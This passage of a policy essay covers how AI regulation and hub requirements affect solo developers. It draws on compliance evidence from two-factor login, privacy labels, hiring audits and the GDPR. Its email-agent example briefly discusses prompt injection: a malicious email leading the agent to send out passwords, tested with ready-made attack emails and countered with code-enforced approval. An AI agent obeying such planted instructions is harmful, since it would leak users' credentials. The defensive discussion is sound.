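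A line at the top of the page would satisfy the first duty, but marking text is harder, so the Commission encourages the makers of base models to build marking in. It is less clear whether the duties apply to a free hobby site, because the Act defines supplying a product on the market as part of a commercial activity, though that can include giving it away. Neither duty requires her to check what the chatbot tells people about kidney beans.

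### The maintainer's agent

Under the Commission's guidelines, an AI agent able to deal with people should also disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't predict when the agent will encounter a person, they should design it to disclose this whenever contact is reasonably likely. The volunteer could do much of this with a default signature on every email the agent sends. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

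The signature wouldn't stop a malicious email from making the agent send out passwords. The EU law closest to that problem is the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. The Act generally doesn't cover a volunteer who gives his software away and makes no money from it. Donations don't change this if he isn't trying to make a profit.

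The Cyber Resilience Act also sets lighter duties for "open-source software stewards". These are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain flaws and incidents, but it can't be fined under the Act. An individual can't be a steward, so these rules would affect the maintainer only indirectly, if a foundation took on his project.

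Companies that sell products containing the volunteer's code have much heavier duties. They must check the components they use, report any flaw they find to whoever maintains the component, and share the fix if they have written one. This puts the work on businesses that earn money from the code, and the volunteer could receive a fix he had no time to write.

### Which creators have to label their work

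Since 2 August 2026, people who use AI professionally have had to label deepfakes. The European Commission explains in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* that a deepfake must resemble something that exists or plausibly could, and falsely appear authentic. A realistic fake video of a flood would probably qualify, but a cartoon dragon would not. Viewers must be able to see or hear the label, so the hidden mark that an AI tool adds is not enough. If a work is obviously artistic or satirical, its creator can disclose the use of AI in a way that doesn't spoil it.

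The labelling duty doesn't apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity. Anyone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional, so a creator with steady advertising income has to label her deepfakes and a hobbyist doesn't. Conventus Law reported that the personal exception in the draft guidelines would not have covered a deepfake of a local mayor shared to criticise his policies. The final version exempts deepfakes that individuals post on social media in a personal capacity. Two people could therefore post the same fake video, with the same risk of misleading viewers, and only one would have to label it.

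Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, and for small businesses the limit is whichever is lower. For a creator with a turnover of €40,000, a single fine could be at most €1,200. If all her work needed labels, and labels reduced her income by the same 7 to 8% that they reduced likes in the TikTok study, she would lose about €3,000 a year. Her income might not fall as much as her likes, and the authorities could fine her more than once, but a creator who thinks only about money might not find compliance worthwhile even if she were sure to be caught.

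### What Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, mostly to delay or simplify it.

| Subject | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
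| Machine-readable marks, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| AI systems that make intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban in the Act | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Simplified documentation form | For small and medium-sized firms | Also for somewhat larger firms |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Ensure a sufficient level | Take measures to support it |

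The simplified form covers only high-risk systems, so none of the three people in the running examples needs it. The consolidated text of *Article 11* on the Commission's website says that the Commission "shall establish" the form, but the Commission appears not to have published one as of early December 2026. In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, it was still asking for comments on a different template. A small firm building a high-risk system has another year before the first deadline, but it can't yet tell how much work the form will save.

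The new ban could matter much more to individuals, because open-source systems are not exempt from it. It covers systems intended to make such images. It also covers a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical changes, if its provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The regulation lists filters, refusal training and cleaning the training data as possible safeguards. Under the regulation, what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the system was released, including as open source.

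The ban clearly covers someone who runs a website that undresses people in photographs. It is less clear whether it covers someone who uploads only a small add-on file for an image model, because the ban applies to AI systems. If the authorities distinguish systems from components as the Commission does for labelling, they may find it hard to use the ban against the uploader, though criminal law may still apply.

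### American laws for large developers

California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a $500 million threshold. Training the cookery model's base on 9 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, roughly one six-hundredth of California's limit. Neither law requires anything of a solo developer, though she could learn more about the models she builds on from the safety reports that large companies publish.

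### Mandatory two-factor login

The best evidence that a requirement can change what individual developers do comes from account security. Two-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone or a physical key. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, had encouraged it for years, but in May 2022 only about 16.5% of its active users had turned it on.

GitHub then announced that everyone who contributed code would have to use two-factor authentication by the end of 2023. It notified people in groups and gave each person 45 days to turn it on. After the deadline, they could delay for one more week before losing access to most of the site until they complied. Twenty-eight days after someone turned it on, GitHub asked them to check that it still worked, so they could fix any mistake before it locked them out.

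In *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024), GitHub reported that 95% of contributors required in 2023 to use two-factor authentication had turned it on. The earlier rate was 16.5%, but that figure covers all active users rather than only contributors, so the rise somewhat overstates the effect. Still, the rise is far larger than reminders usually achieve. GitHub didn't say how many of the remaining 5% had stopped contributing because of the rule and how many had already lost interest.

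In 2022 PyPI, the Python package site, began requiring two-factor login from maintainers of its most important projects, the top 1% by downloads, and Google supplied about 4,000 free security keys for them. From January 2024, everyone who managed a project needed two-factor login.

After PyPI classed the package atomicwrites as critical, its volunteer maintainer deleted it and uploaded it again to lose that status. This removed the old versions and broke other people's software. PyPI's administrators later restored them. The maintainer wrote that he would rather write code for fun and work on supply-chain security only when paid. His case doesn't show how common such reactions are, but even one can cause trouble when thousands of projects depend on the same volunteer.

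Two-factor login also protects accounts. Google reported in *How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (2019) that codes sent by text message blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks on its accounts and 76% of targeted ones. But attackers can steal the codes. In September 2025, an attacker sent a JavaScript maintainer to a fake login page, captured his password and code, and published malicious versions of packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. A physical security key would probably have stopped this, because it doesn't work on a fake site.

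### Apple's privacy labels

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to tell it what data an app collects before they can publish or update the app, and it displays their answers as a label in the App Store. This is much closer to a compulsory model card than a two-factor login requirement is, because developers have to describe their product.

Balash and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store*, tracked over 1.6 million apps. Nearly two years after Apple began requiring privacy labels for new and updated apps, 70.1% had one. Most of the growth came from new apps, since owners of old apps could avoid adding a label by never updating them. Of the apps with labels, 41.8% claimed to collect no data. The researchers did not test the apps, but suspected that many developers had chosen this answer because they had to pick one. Developers who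 had added a label almost never changed it.

In *Goodbye Tracking?*, Kollnig and colleagues (2022) tested 1,759 apps from Apple's UK store, of which 22.2% were labelled as collecting no data. Of those, 80.2% contained at least one tracking library, and 68.6% (about 15% of the whole sample) contacted a known tracking company's server when first opened. Apple lets developers leave some kinds of data off the label, so a few of these labels may have been technically correct.

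Many mistakes were probably honest. Li and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 iOS developers for *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* and found that developers misunderstood Apple's terms and did not always know what data other companies' code collected. The cookery developer would be in the same position if a hub required her to state whether her model was safe for children. She hasn't tested it and didn't train the base model, but she would have to choose one of the listed answers.

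### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer who uses software to score or recommend job candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and sex category, which is the category's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any category. If a tool recommends 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8.

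Few audits appeared. The same paper cites a count of nineteen in the first six months. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit report, but the rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and an outsider can't see how much it influences a hiring decision.

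State auditors later examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), they found 17 possible violations at the 32 companies they reviewed, while the city's agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints.

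Fines start at $500 (*Designing for Ethical AI*, 2026). If the agency caught one violation in 17, the expected first fine would be about $29, and most employers were never reviewed. Later fines are higher, but an employer would have to expect many of them before an independent audit would save money. Publishing a poor impact ratio could also give rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination claim, so honest compliance might cost more than the audit.

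The law also left much of the audit unspecified. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors largely decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Although the impact ratio is a single number, two auditors could arrive at it in different ways.

Many of these employers had lawyers and personnel departments. If they could fail to comply with so little risk, a solo developer probably risks even less under a similar law, because an agency that can't reliably check 32 companies won't check individual developers.

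### What happened to small apps under the GDPR

The EU's GDPR has much larger fines and applies to nearly everyone who handles personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million Android apps and estimates that the regulation led about a third of available apps to leave Google's store when it took effect in 2018. In the following quarters, the number of new apps fell by half.

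Some of the apps' departures may be a good result. It was good to lose a torch app that copied people's contact lists, and many apps in any store are abandoned or have hardly any users. The researchers worry more about the new apps that were never released, because nobody can predict which new apps will become popular. Their model of the market suggests that, in the long run, the law reduces both app use and the benefit people get from apps by about a third. The model doesn't put a value on the privacy people gained. It also relies heavily on the timing of the change, so anything else that altered the store in 2018 could distort the result.

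The effect makes financial sense, because a person who earns $200 a year from an app will withdraw it if compliance costs $500. Most fine-tunes on model hubs earn nothing, so a broad legal duty could lead their publishers to withdraw a great many of them, including harmless ones, even if hardly anyone were fined.

### Why two-factor login worked better

| Requirement | What people have to do | Who checks | If they don't |
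| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub's two-factor login | Turn on one setting | Software, at every login | They can't contribute code |
| Apple's privacy labels | Describe all the data an app collects | Almost nobody, beyond whether a label is there | They can't publish or update the app |
| New York's hiring audits | Pay for an audit every year and publish it | A city agency | A fine, from $500 |
| The GDPR | Meet many duties that depend on the business | National authorities | A fine, potentially very large |

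GitHub asked for one action, supplied the tool to do it, and refused access to people who hadn't done it. Cyber Essentials also had a short list of requirements, but most firms didn't lose access to anything by ignoring it, and few followed it.

Apple also had a gate and provided a form, so these two features are not enough. With two-factor login, software checks the protection directly, and a maintainer can't log in with a fake security key. A privacy label only describes how an app handles data, and a developer can get through Apple's gate just as easily with a false one. Most of what guidance asks for in a model card is also description that could be false and still pass such a gate.

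Maintainers also had some reason of their own to comply with GitHub's rule, because a stolen account hurts its owner as well as other people. A safety rule for AI models would lack that advantage. And GitHub is hard to leave because other contributors and years of work are already there. The same rule on a small site might have lost far more than 5%.

### What model hubs enforce

Hugging Face enforces very little of its own documentation advice. It lets people publish a model without a card. If there is a card, its software checks the metadata at the top. It rejects an upload if the licence name isn't on the hub's list, and shows the permitted values, but it accepts an upload that leaves the licence out. The rule keeps the site's search filters working, and Hugging Face could use the same kind of check to enforce stricter requirements.

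The hub also scans uploaded files for malware and displays the result, without publishers having to do anything. A model's owner can make it "gated", so that people must agree to terms or share their contact details before downloading it. The site doesn't require owners to do this.

Civitai, a hub for image models, has gone further because its users caused more obvious harm. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate identifiable people, most of them hosted on Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women. Making one took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a home computer. Many were intended for sexual images, although Civitai's rules already forbade sexual images of real people.

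In May 2025, Civitai banned all models and images that depict real people, including harmless ones. It had been under pressure from payment companies and also cited new laws. The new rule was much easier to apply than the old one because moderators only had to recognise that a model imitated a real person, not guess how people would use it.

Two months later, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025) that users had saved models from Civitai and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. That is about one-seventh of the earlier count of 35,000, though the two counts used different methods. Nobody knows how many people kept private copies or moved to other sites. The ban probably made the models harder for casual users to find, but there is no published estimate of whether fewer people became victims.

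Civitai also shows how a small platform may respond to legal requirements it cannot meet. In July 2025 it blocked visitors from the UK, saying that a small team could not comply with the country's Online Safety Act. The block shut out honest British hobbyists too, while anyone willing to hide their location could still get in.

A model hub's publishing requirements seem most useful when software can check them, such as whether the publisher named the base model or whether a standard test finds that fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. The hub could run that test itself, as it already does with malware scans. If it has to ask a question whose answer it can't check, it should accept "not tested". Otherwise publishers are likely to give inaccurate answers in their model cards, as some app developers do when they declare that their apps collect no data.

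### Should fine-tuners have legal duties?

The strongest case for regulating downstream developers is that their modifications can make a model more capable or weaken its safeguards, which may defeat rules that apply only to the original developer. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung make this argument in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025). They would first require the maker of the base model to reduce the risks of modification, but they think direct rules for downstream developers may also be justified where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They acknowledge that downstream developers are so numerous and varied that regulating them would be difficult and could hold back innovation.

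The deepfake models on Civitai support part of this argument. Individuals made them cheaply by modifying general image models, and the harm came from the modification. A law that covered only the companies behind the base models would not have applied to the people who chose a particular woman and trained a model to generate her likeness.

On the other side, GitHub, Hugging Face and several other organisations published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* in 2023, while the law was still being negotiated. They wanted the Act to make clear that collaborating on open-source components and publishing them in a public repository would not by itself make someone subject to it. They argued that people share unfinished work so that others can examine and improve it, and that duties should fall on those who turn it into a product. Evidence from the GDPR gives this argument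 some support. A student who uploads an experiment has no revenue to pay for legal advice, and she can avoid the problem by keeping her work private.

The EU has mostly taken the second side, but its one-third test fits neither argument well. The test measures the computing power used in training, but a dangerous change can take very little. The cookery model and a model trained on 20 pictures of a neighbour are both far below the threshold. The new ban on non-consensual intimate images separates them much better, because it depends on what a system produces and how its provider tried to prevent such images.

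I think the evidence favours narrow bans on specific harms, and gates on hubs for things software can check, over a general duty on small developers to document risks. This depends on how much harm their models cause, and we have poor figures for that. If investigators traced serious incidents to the models involved and found that half came from hobbyists' fine-tunes, the case for direct duties would be much stronger. A duty on millions of hobbyists would be hard to defend if nearly all the incidents came from a few large companies' products.

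Researchers could also count the intimate-image tools available to people in the EU before and after the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, including those on small sites and in private groups, and compare the change with countries that have no such ban. They would also need to count ordinary image models, to see whether publishers of harmless models left. A large fall in abusive tools with little change in the rest would support legal duties for small actors. If most of the tools reappeared elsewhere within weeks while hobbyists stopped publishing, the evidence would favor keeping these duties voluntary.

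A hub could measure the effect of a requirement more precisely by applying it only above a download threshold. Suppose Hugging Face required a safety test once a model passed 1,000 downloads a month. Researchers could then compare models just above that number with models just below it, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. They would have to watch for publishers who split a popular model into several copies to stay under the threshold, much as the maintainer of atomicwrites tried to avoid a requirement by deleting his package.

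## How to write and deliver guidance for small actors

Hubs, toolmakers and narrow legal bans can remove part of the risk from small developers' work. Somebody still has to write instructions for the rest, and the people who need them may have less than an hour to spare. A writer could turn a long guidance document into a short one in six steps:

1. List every action in the full guidance, with the minutes it takes and the harm it prevents.
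2. Give each action to whoever can do it most cheaply: a platform, an upstream developer, a tool or the person.
3. Rank the person's remaining actions by harm prevented per minute, and stop at a time limit.
4. Write each one as an action with a visible end.
5. Deliver the list at the moment of publishing.
6. State when the person must move to the fuller version.

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. The evidence for its parts comes mostly from medicine, where guideline writers have the same problem.

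### Counting minutes and sharing out the work

*Is ‘too much medicine’ a guideline‐driven phenomenon?* cites a simulation in which American family doctors with 2,500 adult patients each would need up to 27 hours per working day to follow every applicable guideline. A committee that judges one recommendation at a time can easily miss the total.

*Labour intensity of guidelines may have a greater effect on adherence* (van den Berg, de Bakker and colleagues, 2009) provides the best evidence that the time guidance takes affects whether people follow it. The study compared 170,677 decisions by 130 Dutch family doctors with the profession's guidelines, and on average 66% of decisions agreed. Advice that lengthened the consultation had less than half the odds of being followed (an odds ratio of 0.46). If doctors followed other advice 66% of the time, they would follow the slower advice about 47%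 of the time. Advice that made a return visit less likely had about three times the odds of being followed, compared with advice that didn't affect the chance of a return visit.

Dutch doctors with more consultations a week were no less likely to follow the guidelines. Differences between recommendations accounted for 84% of the variation, so a writer can probably gain more by changing the recommendations than by looking for readers with more free time. But hobbyists may well differ from one another more than these doctors do.

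Experts can be poor judges of how long advice takes to follow. Van den Berg's team asked three practising doctors whether each piece of advice would lengthen a consultation, and all three agreed on only 32% of items. They agreed on 10% when asked whether the patient would come back. A writer should therefore watch a few real users follow the guidance and time them.

Some researchers now measure the "time needed to treat". *Health dialogue intervention versus opportunistic screening in primary care* defines one version as the clinician time needed to improve the outcome for one person. Writers of AI guidance can do the same calculation. If a check takes ten minutes and prevents one serious injury for every 500 developers who do it, preventing one injury takes 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours. The writer can time the check but will usually have to guess the 1 in 500, and she should publish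 that guess so that others can correct it.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already does something similar for its voluntary security goals. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure*, each goal has ratings for cost, impact and ease of implementation, though the ratings apply mainly to ordinary IT systems. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA merged three goals into other parts of the document because users found them "confusing or underutilized".

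For step 2, the writer has to ask how many people would otherwise repeat the same work. A hub that spends 100 hours automating a ten-minute check breaks even once 600 developers have used it. Some actions have to stay with the person, however, because only they know the answer, such as which readers the cookery developer had in mind.

### Ranking, wording and timing

When guidance doesn't rank its recommendations, readers have to rank them themselves. In focus groups described in *Characteristics of communication guidelines that facilitate or impede guideline use*, doctors said that every recommendation seemed equally important because the guidelines set no clear priorities. Following all the recommendations took more time than a consultation allowed.

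The writer should set the time limit before ranking actions, or she will be tempted to extend it to fit a favourite. She should also treat linked actions as one item. For instance, a developer can't report her model's worst answer unless she has tested the model.

Clear, specific wording also helps people follow guidance. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites a Dutch study in which doctors followed vague recommendations 35% of the time and clear ones 67%. The clear recommendations may also have been easier to carry out, but an experiment by Shekelle and colleagues also supports specific wording. They gave doctors descriptions of imaginary patients and either specific or non-specific advice on ordering tests. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reports that doctors given the specific advice ordered more of the tests that patients needed and fewer of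 those they didn't.

An action has a visible end if readers can tell without an expert that they have finished it. A developer told to "Put these 30 questions to your model and mark each answer" has finished once all 30 answers are marked, but one told to "Consider the risks to vulnerable users, where appropriate" can't tell when to stop.

On Hugging Face, a form at the point of publishing reaches nearly everyone. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a card on 66.4% of the site's models and on 99.5% of its Spaces, which are demo applications that won't run without a card containing their settings. The researchers counted any card file, including ones with nothing useful in them, so the figures don't measure the cards' quality. The researchers suggest that hubs could also check a repository for missing AI Act documentation and prompt its owner, much as GitHub warns about insecure components.

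The last step needs a trigger that the person or the hub can observe, such as a number of downloads or a new kind of user. If the trigger is "when your project becomes significant," the person won't know when to act.

### Items that a time limit may never cut

A time limit could remove the one action that would have prevented a death. If a life again counts as $10 million, a three-minute warning about home canning with a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving one is worth $333 a minute and goes to the top of the list. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the warning is worth 33 cents a minute and probably drops off. Writers rarely have good enough data to tell these cases apart, so the ranking is unreliable for rare, fatal harms.

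*Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends "hard-gates" for severe or irreversible harm. For content such as child sexual exploitation or self-harm, no test failures are acceptable. One of its examples is Litmus, a testing service for government agencies. Litmus has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. An application could fail 80 prompts and still reach that mark, but even one failure on a high-stakes question calls for investigation.

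A comparable rule for short guidance would keep an item, whatever its rank, if three things are true:

- the harm is death, serious injury, sexual abuse or another loss from which the victim can't recover;
- the writer can explain in one sentence how this person's model, tool or post could cause it;
- the action would make the harm less likely, and nobody better placed is already taking it.

These items go on the list first, and other items fill the remaining time in ranked order. If these items alone exceed the time limit, the short version is unsuitable, and the person has to use the fuller guidance, find help or hold back the risky feature.

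The second condition limits the length of the list, which matters because security professionals in an earlier study named 118 different actions as top-five priorities. For example, help with biological weapons is a grave harm, but fine-tuning a model on a few thousand recipes adds no knowledge of such weapons. The remaining danger is that fine-tuning has weakened the base model's refusals, and the hub can test for that.

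Passing a hard gate doesn't prove that a model is safe. IMDA warns that an application may still produce such content in unusual cases.

### The cookery model in 45 minutes

All the times and harm scores in these three designs are estimates for illustration.

Step 2 saves the cookery developer a good deal of work. Her training software fills in the base model, licence, hardware and carbon figures. The hub runs a refusal test on both her model and the base model, because IMDA advises that an application should be at least as safe as the model it is built on. A public body writes 30 food questions once for everybody, each with a note on what a dangerous answer looks like. From the note on the slow-cooker question, she knows to check that the model's answer includes boiling dried kidney beans first.

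The harm scores below are shares of all the avoidable harm her model might do, out of 100.

| Action left for her | Minutes | Harm score | Score per minute | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State what she has and hasn't tested | 2 | 8 | 4.0 | Keep |
| Say whom the model is for, and one use to avoid | 3 | 9 | 3.0 | Keep |
| Give a contact address that she reads | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | Keep |
| Mark answers to the 30 questions and publish the worst | 35 | 42 | 1.2 | Keep |
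| Describe the training data | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | Cut |
| Compare answers across cuisines and languages | 120 | 10 | 0.08 | Cut |
| Consult parents and people with allergies | 600 | 15 | 0.03 | Cut |

The four items she keeps take 42 minutes and cover 63 points. The other three would add 29 points but take another 12 hours, so they belong in an optional second part. The food questions would stay even if the limit were 15 minutes, because a wrong answer about beans or canning can seriously injure someone. With that shorter limit, the hub would need to do more of the marking.

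Two of her items could read:

- "Mark each of the 30 answers safe or unsafe, using the note beside it. Copy the worst one onto your card. You have finished when all 30 have a mark and the card shows that answer."
- "Complete this sentence on your card: 'I tested this model on ____. I did not test it on ____.' If you tested nothing, write 'nothing' in the first gap."

Even if all thirty answers are safe, the model could still fail on up to about 10% of similar questions. The test is a spot check for known dangers, which Chae and colleagues recommend as the minimum after any fine-tuning. If an answer could poison someone, she should fix the model before putting it on a public chat page.

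She moves to the fuller version when she opens such a page, intends the model for children or people on medical diets, or gets more than 1,000 downloads in a month. That version would include the 300 questions from the earlier example.

### The email agent in four hours

A volunteer with 260 hours a year could reasonably give four hours to safety before the first release and 20 minutes a month afterwards. That is eight hours in the first year, or about 3% of the volunteer's time.

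GitHub already enforces two-factor login for him, and the model's maker can train it to resist hidden instructions. If the software library he builds on included an approval function, the first item below might take 20 minutes instead of two hours.

| Action left for him | Estimated time | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the agent wait for approval before it sends, deletes or runs anything | 2 hours | Keep |
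| Try ten ready-made attack emails on a fresh installation | 1 hour | Keep |
| Accept connections only from the user's own computer by default | 30 minutes | Keep |
| Turn on private security reports and send a test | 15 minutes | Keep |
| List in the README what the agent can read and do | 10 minutes | Keep |
| Write a full assessment of possible attacks | 10 hours | Cut |
| Have a second person approve every code change | Impossible alone | Cut until someone joins him |

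The first two stay under the rule for grave risks, because people could lose their savings if an agent sends their banking passwords to a stranger.

Professional developers seem to accept this kind of approval step. Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026), in *What Should I Do?*, asked developers at Microsoft, GitHub and Pfizer to rate 35 guidelines for using AI in their own work. One was to have AI make changes in small steps and hold consequential ones for human sign-off. Of those who gave a definite answer, 98% found it relevant and 94% wanted to adopt it. One developer asked for human gates enforced through "hooks, vs prompts", meaning in the program's code instead of in instructions to the model. This matters for the email agent because a malicious email might cause the model to ignore an instruction.

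Too many approval requests would teach users to click yes without reading. IMDA lists decision fatigue among the reasons that human oversight fails, so the agent shouldn't ask before harmless actions such as opening a calendar. His two most important items could read:

- "Make the program itself wait for the user's yes before it sends a message, deletes a file or runs a command. On a fresh installation, tell the agent to email you. You have finished when nothing arrives until you click yes."
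- "Turn on private security reports and ask a friend to send one. You have finished when you have read it and replied. Set a monthly reminder to check for more."

He should move to the fuller version when a second maintainer joins, when a company builds the agent into a product, or when the agent can make payments. The higher levels of the OpenSSF checklist would then suit him better. Singapore also has a framework for agents, which was updated in May 2026 with real-world case studies, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*. The framework is for organisations, so a lone volunteer would find much of it hard to apply.

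### AI-made video in two minutes a post

The creator has to repeat her checks for every post, so her time limit must be much tighter. At two minutes per post, checking 200 posts a year would take less than seven hours. The editing tool should add the machine-readable mark, and the social media site should keep it when processing the upload.

She keeps four actions that take an estimated 100 seconds in total: deciding whether the video looks real (20 seconds), checking whether it shows a real person (10), switching on the label (40) and looking at the published post (30). She cuts the list of every AI tool she used, the archive of prompts and the written AI policy, because none of them would keep a viewer from mistaking a fake flood for a real one.

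Two of the items could read:

- "If viewers could think a camera recorded this, switch on the AI label. You have finished when you can see the label on the published post while logged out."
- "Does this show a real person naked or in a sexual scene? Without that person's written agreement to this image, delete it. If the person is under 18, never make or post it."

The second stays under the rule for grave risks, although most creators will quickly answer no. It may also be the easier one to follow. Van den Berg's team cites research in which doctors followed advice against prescribing a drug better than advice to prescribe one.

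Labelling will probably meet more resistance. Choudhuri and colleagues included a guideline on marking AI-generated contributions. Although 95% of developers found it relevant, only 81% wanted to adopt it, compared with 89% across all the guidelines. These developers were employees labelling work for colleagues. A creator who expects to lose viewers has more reason to hesitate, even if the instruction is clearly worded.

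She should move to the European Union's full code when she starts earning regularly from a European audience, or when she makes realistic videos about elections or other news.

### Four existing short formats

*The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) collects more than 250 tools and resources for small and mid-sized teams, including people who only fine-tune. Chae and colleagues propose that open-weight models have a safety card as well as the ordinary model card. The other two are IMDA's kit and the developers' guidelines, and none of the four follows all six steps.

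| Step | Cheatsheet | Safety card | Starter Kit | Developers' guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Minutes and harm | No | No | Partly: rates risks by severity and likelihood | No |
| 2. Cheapest actor | Partly: points to ready-made tools | Partly: hubs could build it in | Partly: supplies tests in a free tool | Partly: divides work between AI and developer |
| 3. Rank and stop | No | Partly: one section is optional | Partly: starts with the most relevant risks | No |
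| 4. Visible end | Rarely | Mostly: boxes and blanks | Yes: pass marks set before testing | Sometimes |
| 5. At publishing | No | Only if a hub adopts it | Nearly: just before launch | No |
| 6. When to do more | Partly: large organisations need more | Partly: after changes to the model | Partly: when stakes are high or results poor | No |

The cheatsheet helps people who know what they are looking for. It lists XSTest, for example, which checks whether a model refuses harmless questions. But it is a sample dated March 2024, and its advice to "Document models thoroughly to the extent possible" leaves a beginner unsure when to stop. Longpre and colleagues observe that the most widely adopted tools often come with code that people can run easily. This is a good reason to give the cookery developer one test that runs at a click instead of a catalogue.

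The safety card lets developers answer many questions with "unknown" or "not tested", which is worth copying. It also has a space for whatever the developer didn't evaluate. Chae and colleagues know that long disclosure forms can fail and say they tried to keep the template proportionate. Even so, they strongly recommend every section except the one on benchmark scores. The cookery developer would face questions about AI feedback during training and resistance to encoded attacks. The boxes for particular subjects cover medicine, law, finance, self-harm and children, but not food.

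IMDA's kit comes closest to the procedure, although it is more than 100 pages long. Developers who lack the resources for a full test may run a suitable subset and repeat only the prompts that gave borderline results. CREX, a startup that produces carbon reports for hotels, didn't know where to begin with AI risks. After guidance from IMDA and Deloitte that a hobbyist won't have, it decided that its main concern was incorrect emissions figures.

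The kit's tests also run in a tool. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows a user choosing a test and a number of prompts, clicking "Run" and receiving a grade from A to E. An A for keeping data private would not show the cookery developer how her app handles beans. She would also need a paid account with a model provider to use the automatic marking in the example.

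Choudhuri and colleagues based their guidelines on accounts from 860 Microsoft developers and had 258 others rate the guidelines a year later. Developers found 92% of the wording clear, but the survey recorded what people wanted to do rather than what they did. The researchers kept all 35 items because a majority supported each one, but majority support is a poor substitute for ranking the items by harm. The researchers caution that the results may differ in open-source projects.

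### Testing a design on real accounts

A hub could test the 45-minute version by giving it to a random selection of new accounts and giving the rest the hub's current template. The main comparison should use only each account's first model, so that a person with 50 uploads doesn't count 50 times.

Suppose the hub wants to know whether the form raises the share of cards with a completed limitations section from 17.4%, the rate Liang and colleagues found in 2022, to 27.4%. The number of accounts per group is approximately:

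n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.174 and p₂ is 0.274. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The two terms in square brackets are 0.1437 and 0.1989, which add up to 0.3426. Then 7.84 × 0.3426 / 0.01 is about 269, so the hub needs roughly 270 accounts in each group.

The hub has to count everyone it assigned, including people who gave up. If 270 accounts saw the form, 70 left without publishing and 74 completed the section, the completion rate is 74/270, or 27.4%. Leaving out the 70 would raise the rate to 37% and make a form that drives people away look successful.

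Testing for a difference in quality requires a larger trial. If only half the completed sections in each group are specific and accurate, the rates to compare are 8.7% and 13.7%, and the same formula gives about 620 accounts per group.

The hub should then see what people do when nobody prompts them. It could turn the form off for an account's second model and check whether the developer still reports a test. If 40% of accounts upload again within six months, each group must start with 675 accounts to include 270 that do. For the email agent, researchers could send a harmless security report three months later and record whether anyone replies. They could check creators' later posts while logged out.

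### Catching paper compliance

Counting completed forms can't show whether developers follow the guidance in practice or only on paper. Chae and colleagues discuss a related worry, "safetywashing", in which an organisation looks safer because it discloses more. They suggest outside audits and checks by platforms.

The most direct check is to repeat the test. A hub could take a random sample of cards that report 30 safe answers, put the same questions to those models and have someone who knows food safety read the results. If one card in five were false, the chance that 20 randomly chosen cards would all be genuine is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so even a small audit would very probably find the problem. The hub should run each question several times, because a model may answer differently the second time.

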